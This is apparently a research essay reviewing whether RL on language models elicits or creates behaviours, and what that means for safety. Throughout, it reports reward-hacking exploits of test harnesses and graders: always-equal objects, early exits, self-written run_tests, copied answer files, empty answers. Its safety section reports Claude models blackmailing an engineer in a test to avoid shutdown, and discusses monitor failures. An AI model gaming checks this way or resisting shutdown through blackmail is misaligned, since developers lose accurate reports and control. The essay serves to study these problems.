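In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang trained Qwen2.5 models on programming-contest problems with a test program that had three flaws. A model could return an object that compared as equal to anything, exit before the tests finished, or interfere with the test configuration. The prompt mentioned none of these. At the end of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model exploited a flaw in 8% of attempts, the 7-billion model in 48% and the 14-billion model in 65%.

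Three sizes are too few to locate a threshold or even to show that one exists, as the rate could rise smoothly between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The 14-billion model also appears to be instruction-tuned and the 7-billion model not, so size may not explain all of the difference between their results. Every model had the same training budget, so the smallest might have reached a higher rate with more training.

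Small models can learn exploits when they encounter them often enough. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to submit answers such as a lone bracket after fine-tuning had made them more common. Those exploits are much simpler than building a Python object that equals everything, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that the threshold depends on whether a model can discover an exploit within a given budget, and a larger base model has more knowledge of Python to draw on.

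Beigi and colleagues also provide some evidence that RL taught the models something. At regular points in training, they showed the 14-billion-parameter model solutions that exploited a flaw and asked it whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it worked. The share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions well rose from a baseline of about 15% to 77%. This share passed 35% about 40 updates before exploits became frequent in the model's own attempts.

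For most of these solutions, the model initially failed to explain the exploit even when shown the solution. This would be surprising if RL had only increased how often the model used a trick it already understood well. But the model may have understood more than it mentioned, since the questions asked for brief answers. Sampling many answers per question from the starting model would help distinguish these explanations.

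### What determines which exploit takes over

If RL amplifies tricks that the model already uses, their starting frequencies should help predict how quickly they become common. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested this by secretly rewarding a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for including a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and took 11 updates to reach half of the stories. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 updates. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had almost reached half after 100 updates.

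The experiment supports a much narrower claim than Prime Intellect's conclusion that there is no safe level of rarity. Before training, 0.16% of the model's stories contained "Tuesday", or about one in 600. At 128 stories per update, the run would have produced about 20 such stories even if training had no effect. The experiment gives no information about a behaviour that the model produces once in a billion attempts.

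Frequency is also only half of what RL needs, as the checker has to accept the exploit too. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", that language models sometimes accept when they grade mathematics. Before training, they measured how often the starting model produced each one, $\hat p$, and how often the grader wrongly accepted it, $\text{FPR}$. With $N$ rollouts per update, the expected number of rewarded exploits is

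$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

An empty answer that the model gives 2% of the time and the grader accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3 in an update of 256 rollouts. In all 12 of the main runs where an exploit took hold, the exploit with the highest exposure did so first. Ranking exploits by the grader's acceptance rate alone identified the first one in six of those runs, and ranking them by the model's starting frequency alone did so in two. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

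This is good evidence for amplification, since measurements before RL identified which exploit would become dominant. But Lyu and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model on empty answers. The original model gave an empty answer only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, about once in 9,200, and without the fine-tuning no exploit took hold in 300 updates.

A longer run might have changed that. The successful exploits had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before they took hold. At the original rate, a run of 300 updates would produce about eight empty answers. Even if the grader accepted every one, the run would need to be roughly 30 to 100 times longer to collect as many rewards. The empty answers might also fade before then, as rare behaviours did in the text-game experiments. If such answers persist, a much larger RL run could produce exploits that smaller runs never showed, through amplification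 alone.

The predictions also applied only to the first exploit in each run. In several runs, a second exploit later replaced the first, even though the second one's exposure before training had been below the level at which any exploit first took hold in the main runs. Once the first exploit became common, the grader's acceptance rate mattered more, and an exploit that the grader accepted more often could take over. A developer who sampled the starting model would have identified the first exploit but might have missed the one that remained at the end.

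### Predicting onset with SimHack

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when exploits would take over a run. They collected 325 RL runs on programming problems, with about 19.3 million rollouts in total. The runs used 33 training setups and Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters.

Most of the runs had a flaw that let the model write its own test function. The prompt said that a function called run_tests would evaluate the solution, but didn't show that function. If the model wrote its own run_tests, the checker ran it and gave full reward when it passed. In the other 20 runs, a model could pass by writing code that worked only for the examples in the question. Deng and colleagues define *onset* as the first update in which at least half of the rollouts exploit the flaw.

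They found that a model's starting exploit rate doesn't determine when onset occurs. A model with a higher starting rate could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. Even from the same starting model, onset changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem, and it varied between repeated runs of the same setup. Onset often came earlier with more rollouts per problem, probably because a rare exploit was then more likely to appear. Putting easy problems first also tended to make onset earlier.

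This is compatible with the Prime Intellect result, where only the rewarded word changed between runs, so its starting frequency could account for most of the difference in speed. SimHack compares runs that differ in much more than one word.

SimHack itself is a small simulator. For every problem, it keeps the probabilities that the model will solve it correctly, exploit the flaw or do something else. It samples imaginary rollouts from those probabilities and then updates them:

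$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t).$$

$S_t$ holds the probabilities for all the problems at update $t$, and $B_t$ is the sampled batch. The multiplier $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens tendencies that already exist on a problem, while $\beta$ can add a tendency because of what happened on other problems. The actual program applies this update to log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. The initial probabilities come from the starting model's attempts, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to data from real runs.

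For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used it to predict onset for the 4-billion-parameter model in eight training setups that weren't used in the fitting, and ran each setup ten times to check the predictions.

| Method | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across setups |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
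| Five real runs of the same setup | 23.5% | 0.67 |

SimHack predicted the median onset better than five real runs did, which shows how much onset varies by chance. One of the eight setups, which had a lower learning rate, had zero error for both methods, probably because its runs never reached onset and so all received the final update as their score. Without that setup, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, which is still good.

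Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four orders for the same set of problems. In real training, the exploit's onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. Because the starting model and the flaw stayed the same, a delay this large means that a developer can't predict when an exploit will take over just by sampling the base model.

The simulator's working at all is the result that best supports the elicitation view. It starts with exploit rates from before RL and a fixed list of three behaviours, so it models RL as changing how often the exploit occurs. The patterns it learned from a small model also carried over to a larger one. The visible-example runs are also consistent with elicitation, because clear hard-coding was fairly rare at first but eventually became dominant.

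The rival view gets some support from $\beta$. An exploit that earns reward on one problem can make the model start exploiting other problems, including ones where it rarely or never did so before. This is an expansion of what the model does if one counts behaviours problem by problem, but amplification if one counts the exploit as a single general habit.

SimHack has little bearing on new combinations or unprecedented techniques. Deng and colleagues needed to know the flaw to label a rollout as an exploit, and they fitted the simulator to runs on the same pool of problems with the same flaw. SimHack couldn't have predicted Composer 2.5's use of the type-checking cache, because nobody had listed that flaw or trained a smaller model with it present.

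### Comparing RL with a search by the frozen model

One way to test whether RL finds exploits that the starting model couldn't is to give RL and the starting model the same number of attempts. Liu, Mou and colleagues did this with simulated regulations in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). For 32 of their environments, they took real rules whose loopholes regulators had later closed, and removed the corrections. Qwen3-30B-A3B had to write plans that scored well under the old rules, and another language model simulated the results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, they prohibited that loophole in the next prompt, so the model had to look for others.

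RL found 61% of the known loopholes. The frozen model found 54% when it used all its attempts in a single pass, and 43% when it saw the same growing list of prohibitions as the RL model. RL therefore searched better, but the frozen model found more than two-thirds as many loopholes either way. The averages don't show how many loopholes both found. News reports and policy documents describe all of these loopholes, so the model may have read about many of them in pretraining.

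Strategies that matched no known correction made up 12.8% of the distinct strategies from RL and 11.3% of those from the frozen model with the list of prohibitions. In environments with invented settings, the figures were 32.6% and 24.9%. This larger gap suggests that RL may have taught the model some new exploits, but a strategy can match no known correction and still be familiar from pretraining.

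### Will RL produce new exploits before new honest skills?

One reason to expect this is that an exploit often takes fewer steps than the honest solution. In one of Thaman's log-searching tasks, an honest solution takes about eight tool calls, but o3 used only two to copy the answer from a file intended for the grader. If each call had a 50% chance of being right, the model would complete the exploit 25% of the time and the honest solution 0.4% of the time. RL would then have far more successful exploits than honest solutions to reinforce.

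Harder tasks increase this advantage. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of experiments that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, an exploit took hold on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On a hard problem, an exploit is often the only rollout in its group that earns any reward, so it gets a large advantage. Prime Intellect also found that its planted word spread fastest when the official task was almost impossible, although it spread quickly when the task was trivial too. Developers who keep adding harder problems, as Cursor does, may therefore keep recreating the conditions that favour exploits.

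A flaw can also recur across thousands of tasks, especially if the same software built them. An exploit of that flaw then has as many chances to appear as a general habit does.

None of this yet shows that the exploits would be *new*. The easier an exploit is to reach, the more likely the base model is to reach it already, so for the shortest exploits, RL should mostly amplify tricks the model already has. RL would produce new exploits sooner than new honest skills only if it could build from easy exploits to elaborate ones faster than it builds up honest skills.

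Developers interfere with that process by removing the flaws they detect. *Maco-RL* describes deleting leftover builds and Git history that reveals answers, and *MiMo-V2.6* describes removing all commits made after the point where a task begins. Thaman's tighter environments cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Once an exploit stops earning reward, it can't serve as a step towards a more elaborate one, whereas developers deliberately provide a series of gradually harder tasks for models to learn to solve honestly.

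But patching may also encourage new exploits. When Beigi and colleagues fixed two of their three flaws partway through training, the model moved to the remaining one, which soon accounted for 85% to 91% of its exploits. When they gave the model an accurate reward for 80 updates, its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%. But after they restored the flawed reward, frequent exploitation returned in 22 updates, compared with 164 the first time. If each patch leaves a slightly harder exploit that is still easier than the honest task, a developer could unintentionally create a series of increasingly difficult exploits. Composer 2.5's use of caches and bytecode could be an early example, but Cursor hasn't published the sequence of exploits and fixes that would show whether it is.

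## Making a forecast from frontier results and past predictions

Several people have published forecasts about RL on language models since 2025, but they mostly predict different things: how many resources further gains will require, how much of a model's ability comes from RL, or what models will achieve.

### Forecasts about RL

In October 2025, Ord thought that another tenfold increase in RL beyond GPT-5 might bring one more jump in reasoning, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He read OpenAI's charts as showing little improvement for the added RL compute, and he expected further scaling to be costly once RL uses as much compute as pretraining. The preprint version, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, adds that most later gains will require trained models to write far more reasoning tokens. This forecast could come true whether RL elicits existing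 abilities or creates new ones, since new abilities can also take a lot of compute to train.

Some readers of Ord's essay expected more from RL. One thought the next three tenfold increases in RL would bring at least as much benefit as the last three, because each lets models make good use of longer reasoning. Another guessed that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL, rather than the million times more that Ord gave. Ord conceded that his line about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence was overstated, but he still expected compute to drive progress less than before.

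*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* objects that better algorithms and chips increase effective compute about tenfold every 1.6 years, even if spending stops growing. If RL got the full benefit, its effective compute would grow a thousandfold in about five years and a millionfold in about ten. Actual growth will probably be slower. *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform*, a running thread of forecasts, points out that many algorithmic improvements stop mattering after a few years, so multiplying them together overstates progress.

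In July 2026, Byrnes wrote that models still got most of their ability from imitation, and that he expected companies to use RL more and more. Part of his evidence was that people can still read models' reasoning. A reward for the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, so if RL had heavily reshaped models, their reasoning should have drifted away from ordinary language. So far it has not drifted very far. A commenter objected that a model could learn new ways of judging what to do next while still writing in familiar words, much as a chess master's notes leave out most of what the master sees. Byrnes accepted that some of this could happen, but denied that RL could *totally* transform a model and leave its reasoning readable.

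Nesov expects much more from RL. In 2025, Nesov took the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues to suggest that no amount of RL of that kind would get a model past what its base model can do in 50 to 400 attempts. A later post calls RLVR the only way language models learn deep skills. The two positions are compatible if the tasks matter more than the amount of training. A commenter on Ord's essay made that case, arguing that RL environments can teach things no natural text contains. In that case, developers might spend 70% of their compute on RL even if 5% would be the best share for skills that text can also teach.

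Nesov estimates that a gigawatt of computing capacity could generate enough tokens in three months for about a billion RL tasks. That capacity would cost about $3 billion and generate 300 trillion tokens, and each task would use about 300,000 tokens for sixteen rollouts of 20,000 tokens each. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that environment companies charge, a billion tasks would cost $200 billion to $2 trillion, so software would have to write nearly all of them. Nesov thinks 2027 is a plausible date for the first systems that find gaps in a model's skills and generate tasks and graders to fill them.

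In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked three researchers what technical obstacle would best explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Millidge answered that models might become extremely good at anything developers put into an environment but never generalise beyond it. He thought this unlikely, because RL already generalises to some extent in practice. John Schulman of Thinking Machines agreed with Millidge about the obstacle and added that weak judgement and poor self-checking keep holding models back. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said it depends on how far today's combination of transformers and RL is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

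Millidge's obstacle would make RL less likely to teach broad new abilities, but it wouldn't show that the elicitation view is right, because a model could learn many narrow skills that its base model lacked and still fail to generalise from any of them.

### How past forecasts did

Few of these forecasts can be scored yet. Scoring Ord's would require a developer to publish how much it gained from its latest tenfold increase in RL. Byrnes's view is hard to score because, as he wrote in a reply in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, he struggles to turn his beliefs about the limits of language models into concrete predictions. He also wrote that if he had made forecasts in 2021 about mathematics or hacking, they would probably have done badly.

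Nesov predicted in 2026 that OpenAI would make GPT-5.5 considerably stronger within months by applying more RL to the same pretrained model. Stronger models followed, but Nesov later suggested that GPT-5.5 might have had less pretraining than its successor, Sol 5.6, in which case the pretrained model had changed as well.

Forecasts of what models would achieve are easier to check. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

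| Target | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
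| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were above average, but the two formal forecasts he got wrong were much too low. Superforecasters and the public did worse. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

But some forecasts were accurate or too aggressive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median for Cybench, a test of hacking, was 20 points too low. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities in the *AI 2027* scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026.

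Any forecast that models are about to stop improving therefore deserves suspicion. We learn little about elicitation by correcting for this error, however, because the benchmarks measure what a model does, not which stage of training taught it. Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and this mistake is more relevant to elicitation. Anyone who took the elicitation view to mean that models couldn't solve open problems made a similar mistake. The view doesn't imply this, because if the base model occasionally produces the needed ideas, making them more frequent may be enough.

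### What the frontier results leave open

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic posted its own refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found ten days earlier without human input. These are new achievements, since computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis was true in many other results.

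Frontier models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so a change outside the model raised its score by about 30 points.

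We can't tell from either result where the ability came from, because developers changed nearly everything at once. According to Nesov, model size probably grew faster from September 2025 to September 2026 than in any other year, past or future. Nesov estimates from prices and hardware that the original GPT-5 had perhaps 600 billion parameters and that the largest models a year later had 10 to 20 trillion. Even before further training, a base model that much larger may do things that the smaller one couldn't. Developers also changed midtraining, ran more RL on new tasks and let finished models think for longer.

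Comparing models that share a base helps somewhat. SemiAnalysis credits 18 months of OpenAI's gains to RL and other post-training alone, because the base, GPT-4o, stayed the same. But contributors to Nesov's thread tested how much OpenAI's models knew about different dates. Nesov concluded from the results that GPT-5 may have had a midtraining update that GPT-4o lacked, which would mean that the base wasn't quite the same even in this best-known example.

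*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, compares the companies' progress on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reasoning RL that OpenAI had got earlier, rather than a boost from coding agents speeding up its research.

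If that is right, the boost was rather sudden. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, an essay from September 2025, had predicted that any acceleration from better RL environments would be gradual. The jumps at two companies are decent evidence that RL matters a great deal in practice, but much weaker evidence that it creates new abilities, because RL that elicited a lot of hidden ability would also produce a jump.

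### Whether the mathematics is new

One could instead look at what kind of results models have produced. After an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, Ruthenis argued that AI mathematics remained "conceptually stale". On this view, the results so far are mostly counterexamples and other constructions that take enormous labour but combine known parts in predictable ways, and none resembles move 37, which surprised expert players in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Ruthenis found it telling that models had produced such a large result from known parts before producing even a small conceptual insight.

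Byrnes agreed and suggested a way to tell the difference. A mathematician who enters an unfamiliar field spends weeks or months confused and comes out with new concepts. Great mathematics has this effect even on experts. But mathematicians with the right background can follow the AI results almost immediately, at least when the company publishes the reasoning. The response to the Exponential Time Hypothesis result fits this description, since the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

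A commenter on Byrnes's July argument said that new mathematics usually recombines familiar parts. Often, the commenter said, a small new idea shows why a known concept matters to a problem where nobody had used it, and most of the resulting proof looks ordinary. Byrnes agreed that this is true of small advances, but said that two centuries of them had taken number theory so far that a newcomer needs years to catch up. He added that AlphaZero built up comparable knowledge of chess and Go within days, and that he saw no sign of RL on language models doing anything similar.

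Byrnes's answer seems right about scale. But his test measures how far a result is from what mathematicians know, while the elicitation view is about how far it is from what the base model does. A proof can consist entirely of familiar steps and still be one the base model wouldn't produce in a trillion attempts, and finding a proof is far harder than following it. The mathematical results so far are evidence against the idea that RL has invented new concepts, but they leave open whether RL taught models to build long arguments that their base models could not.

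Another participant in the Ruthenis thread pointed out that the Navier–Stokes result required thousands of agents to stay coordinated on one problem. This coordination may be a better place than the proof to look for something RL taught, because human writing contains few examples of how to coordinate so many agents.

### Improving beyond the compute used in training

Finished models may also produce solutions longer than any they practised. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls this *compute extrapolation*. Suppose 99% of a model's training compute went to tasks that each used at most $N$ compute. The model extrapolates if its performance keeps rising when it uses more than $N$ on a task. The 99% threshold prevents a single enormous training task from changing whether the model counts as extrapolating.

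Tillman describes extrapolation with two numbers. The *ceiling* is the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. If $N$ corresponds to 100,000 tokens and a model improves up to 2 million, its ceiling is 20. The *slope* is the rate of improvement beyond $N$ divided by the rate up to $N$. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points up to $N$ and 5 points beyond it, the slope is 0.5.

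Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 barely extrapolated, and that developers began to master extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, perhaps in just a few domains. Outsiders can't measure extrapolation properly because companies don't publish how much compute their training tasks used. He expects the highest ceilings in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can easily recognise partial progress.

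That condition matters a lot for elicitation. In the earlier 20-step example, recognising each correct step and restarting from it cut the number of attempts from $10^{20}$ to about 200. A model that recognises its own progress can do this itself. RL might therefore have made enormous solutions reachable by strengthening one fairly ordinary habit, such as keeping notes and returning to the last promising point.

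If a model trained on rollouts of up to 100,000 tokens finds a proof after 100 million, RL can't have rewarded that proof or any attempt close to that long. The whole solution is then new relative to both the RL rollouts and the base model. It comes directly from the model's search during use, but we would still need to know which stage of training made such a long search productive.

Developers could find out by giving the base model the same 100 million tokens, once as 1,000 separate attempts and once as a single long attempt with the same note-taking tools. If the base model solved the problem in either setup, it had the ability before RL. If it failed in both while the RL model succeeded, RL probably taught the model how to sustain the search. Published comparisons don't help much because even Yang's stopped at 64,000 tokens per attempt.

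### Three scenarios

A useful forecast needs a test that could prove it wrong. One such test would use tasks of about 100 steps that a frontier model at the end of 2027 completes at least half the time, where a step is one tool call and the reasoning before it. The model's checkpoint from just before RL would get 10,000 attempts at each task, with the same tools and token limit. It would then start from each intermediate point of a successful run and get 10,000 tries at a correct next step. The second part would take about as much compute as the first.

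| Scenario | Result of the test | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| The view holds | The base completes at least 90% of the tasks | 30% |
| It holds per step but fails for whole behaviours | The base completes fewer, but on at least 90% of the tasks it fails, it sometimes takes every step | 60% |
| The view fails | On more than 10% of the tasks it fails, there is a step that the base never takes | 10% |

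These probabilities are judgements. The first scenario gets 30% because comparisons of open models have found so little that only the RL model can do, and because new base models learn from earlier models' rollouts. The second gets the most because small differences in accuracy per step compound over long tasks. A base model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so 10,000 attempts would usually include no success. If the finished model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it completes the task in 61% of attempts. The third scenario gets only 10% because the evidence so far includes no clear case of RL teaching a language model a step that its base model never took.

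The next table shows how far each observation should move these numbers. The middle column gives the relative likelihood of the observation under the three scenarios, in the same order. The updated probabilities come from multiplying each starting probability by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| Observation | Relative likelihood | New probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A developer runs the test on one frontier model, and the base completes nearly every task | 10 : 1 : 1 | 81%, 16%, 3% |
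| The base fails many whole tasks but takes all their steps | 1 : 10 : 2 | 5%, 92%, 3% |
| The base never takes certain steps, even in a second batch of samples, and RL used no hints or borrowed solutions | 1 : 1 : 20 | 10%, 21%, 69% |
| More RL on one base stops helping, despite new, harder tasks and several different recipes | 4 : 2 : 1 | 48%, 48%, 4% |
| A model produces mathematics that specialists need months to absorb | 1 : 2 : 4 | 16%, 63%, 21% |
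| Models' reasoning becomes unreadable while their results keep improving | 1 : 1 : 2 | 27%, 55%, 18% |
| A new model solves another famous problem after its base, RL and thinking time all changed | 1 : 1 : 1 | 30%, 60%, 10% |

The likelihoods are rough, and readers who disagree can substitute their own. Related observations, such as two tests of the same model, shouldn't count twice. Results in the first three rows should change the forecast a lot because they compare a model with its own base. A result in the last row should barely change it, however impressive, because we'd expect more such results under all three scenarios.

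The forecast also depends on the choice of base model. If developers keep adding RL rollouts to midtraining data, the first scenario will become more likely with each generation. For a base model trained without any text from RL-trained models, starting probabilities of about 15%, 65% and 20% would be more reasonable.

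## What to do about safety under each outcome

If RL only makes existing behaviours more frequent, a developer can look for the dangerous ones before RL starts. If RL also creates behaviours, that search will miss some of them, and the developer will also need safety measures during or after the run. The forecast assigns most of its probability to an intermediate case, where the base model can take every step of a long task but almost never completes it. Testers can still find dangerous behaviour in advance in that case by examining single steps, but if they only sample whole attempts, they will probably miss it, as they would a new behaviour.

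### Whether elicited behaviour is safer

RL can be dangerous even if it only elicits what a model already knows, because it can make rare harmful behavior common. Suppose a base model deletes records of its own mistakes in 0.1% of the cases where it could, and RL raises this to 90%. Over a million such cases, deletions rise from 1,000 to 900,000. If an act of sabotage takes five steps and RL raises the chance of each from 0.1% to 90%, the chance of completing all five rises from one in $10^{15}$ to 59%.

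It also doesn't follow that anything RL creates must be harmful or hidden. AlphaZero's chess was new and harmless. Even Byrnes, who is far more worried about RL than most, writes in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) that he is happy for ruthless goal-seeking systems to play chess or design chips. New behaviour can also be easy to spot. An agent that decompiles a library, for example, leaves a record of tool calls. Some familiar behaviour is harder to catch. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors did very badly on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

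Novelty probably does weaken one safeguard, inspecting the network's internal activity. In February 2026, Anthropic set out its *persona selection model*, the idea that pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters and later training selects and refines one as the assistant. If the assistant's deception reuses what the model learned from deceptive people in its pretraining text, auditors have plenty of examples to help them find it. They would have fewer examples of a form of deception that RL built from scratch.

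### The dilution argument

Byrnes argues that a model's dispositions depend on where its abilities came from. A system that becomes capable by imitating skilled people also picks up their ordinary restraint, while one that searches for whatever actions score highest, as RL does, will be ruthless by default. Such training turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". In July 2026 he applied this to language models, which he thinks have some niceness from imitation that RL gradually dilutes. He considers it a bad sign that RL has already caused obvious misbehaviour even though, in his view, it has contributed so little to what models can do.

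*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* made a similar case in late 2024, when reasoning models were new, arguing that rewarding final results encourages strategic planning and makes written reasoning less trustworthy. A commenter replied that, for the same overall ability, a weaker language model that reasons in writing is easier to oversee than a stronger one that works everything out internally. The post's author answered that developers shouldn't treat the level of ability as fixed. Both points seem right, because RL can make a model riskier by making it more capable and still be a safer way to reach that capability than the alternatives.

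Proving the elicitation view would weaken the dilution argument less than one might expect. Pretraining text depicts ruthless people as well as kind ones, so RL could make a model ruthless just by favouring conduct it could already imitate. Human-like models can also behave badly without RL. According to Byrnes, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot had no RL and was badly misaligned in a very human way.

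Nobody has measured how quickly dilution happens, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know. Some evidence suggests it will be slow. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work showing that RL on a model's own rollouts favours solutions close to the base model, and other work showing that behaviour from pretraining is hard to remove later. However, the closest solution that earns the reward may still be a cheat. Anthropic expects the case for treating later training as elicitation to weaken as RL grows, though it noticed no such change during 2025. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that weak RL will look like choosing between characters, but that this description will fail completely for strong RL. None of these sources gives a rate or an amount of RL at which the change would happen.

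Developers can also design training to limit the damage. One method is *inoculation prompting*, where the prompt permits a bad behaviour that training might reward by accident. Anthropic compares this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully the way praise for real bullying would. Another method is to keep mixing safety examples into later training.

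Another reply is that imitation supplies some of the bad conduct. Anthropic reports that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips, a standard example from stories about AI. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test to avoid being shut down, and concluded that RL was probably not the source. Safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so when the model had tools and a dramatic scenario, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AIs. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

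### Shaping dispositions before RL

If pretraining text supplies bad examples, developers can add good ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, January 2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the data was synthetic documents in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose either an aligned action or a misaligned one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to themselves. Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. Some scenarios were drawn from articles and others from a textbook, and the synthetic documents covered only those from articles.

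| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect also persisted after supervised fine-tuning and further training on pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with aligned documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. It also scored two to four points lower on general benchmarks. But picking one of two written options is very different from acting as an agent, and Tice and colleagues did not test RLVR.

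For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers took a pretrained model similar in size to o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents, about 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on as many misaligned documents and a third on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

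The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents:

- On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three models came out in the expected order, but with smaller gaps.
- On five of seven chat tests, the copies with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The aligned copy did better on blackmail, and the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being.
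- On tests of agents, which covered things like secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible programming tasks, the average scores of all three models were not significantly different.

This is fairly strong evidence that a modest number of such documents, added late, doesn't protect an agent after reasoning RL. It is also evidence against simple dilution, because alignment scores rose during RL on every chat test except blackmail, even without safety training. RL affected the scores more than the documents did, but it mostly improved them. But the scores may have risen because the model learned to recognise tests, and OpenAI did not control for this. OpenAI also doesn't report how much compute the RL used, so we can't tell from this result what happens when RL uses nearly as much compute as pretraining.

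The timing of the documents may explain part of the failure. Tice and colleagues found that adding them only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout: the finished models made misaligned choices 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a much larger benefit from starting early. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written constitution of values, into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, from the start for some models and only at the end for others.

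In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, starting early reduced risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by about 4 percentage points more than starting late. In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the advantage was 19 points. Starting late was enough to make models resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. So OpenAI may have tested the weaker version of the idea, although two model sizes are too few to show that the advantage keeps growing.

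Minder and colleagues also fine-tuned the models further on chemistry texts, and the rate of harmful answers to one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the new data brought the rate back to about 2%. They acknowledge that whether any of this survives RL is still an open problem.

Kutasov and colleagues report the most encouraging result on RL. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through RL. However, they used only RL environments that target harmlessness, the kind most likely to preserve good conduct. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning exploits when the environment rewards them.

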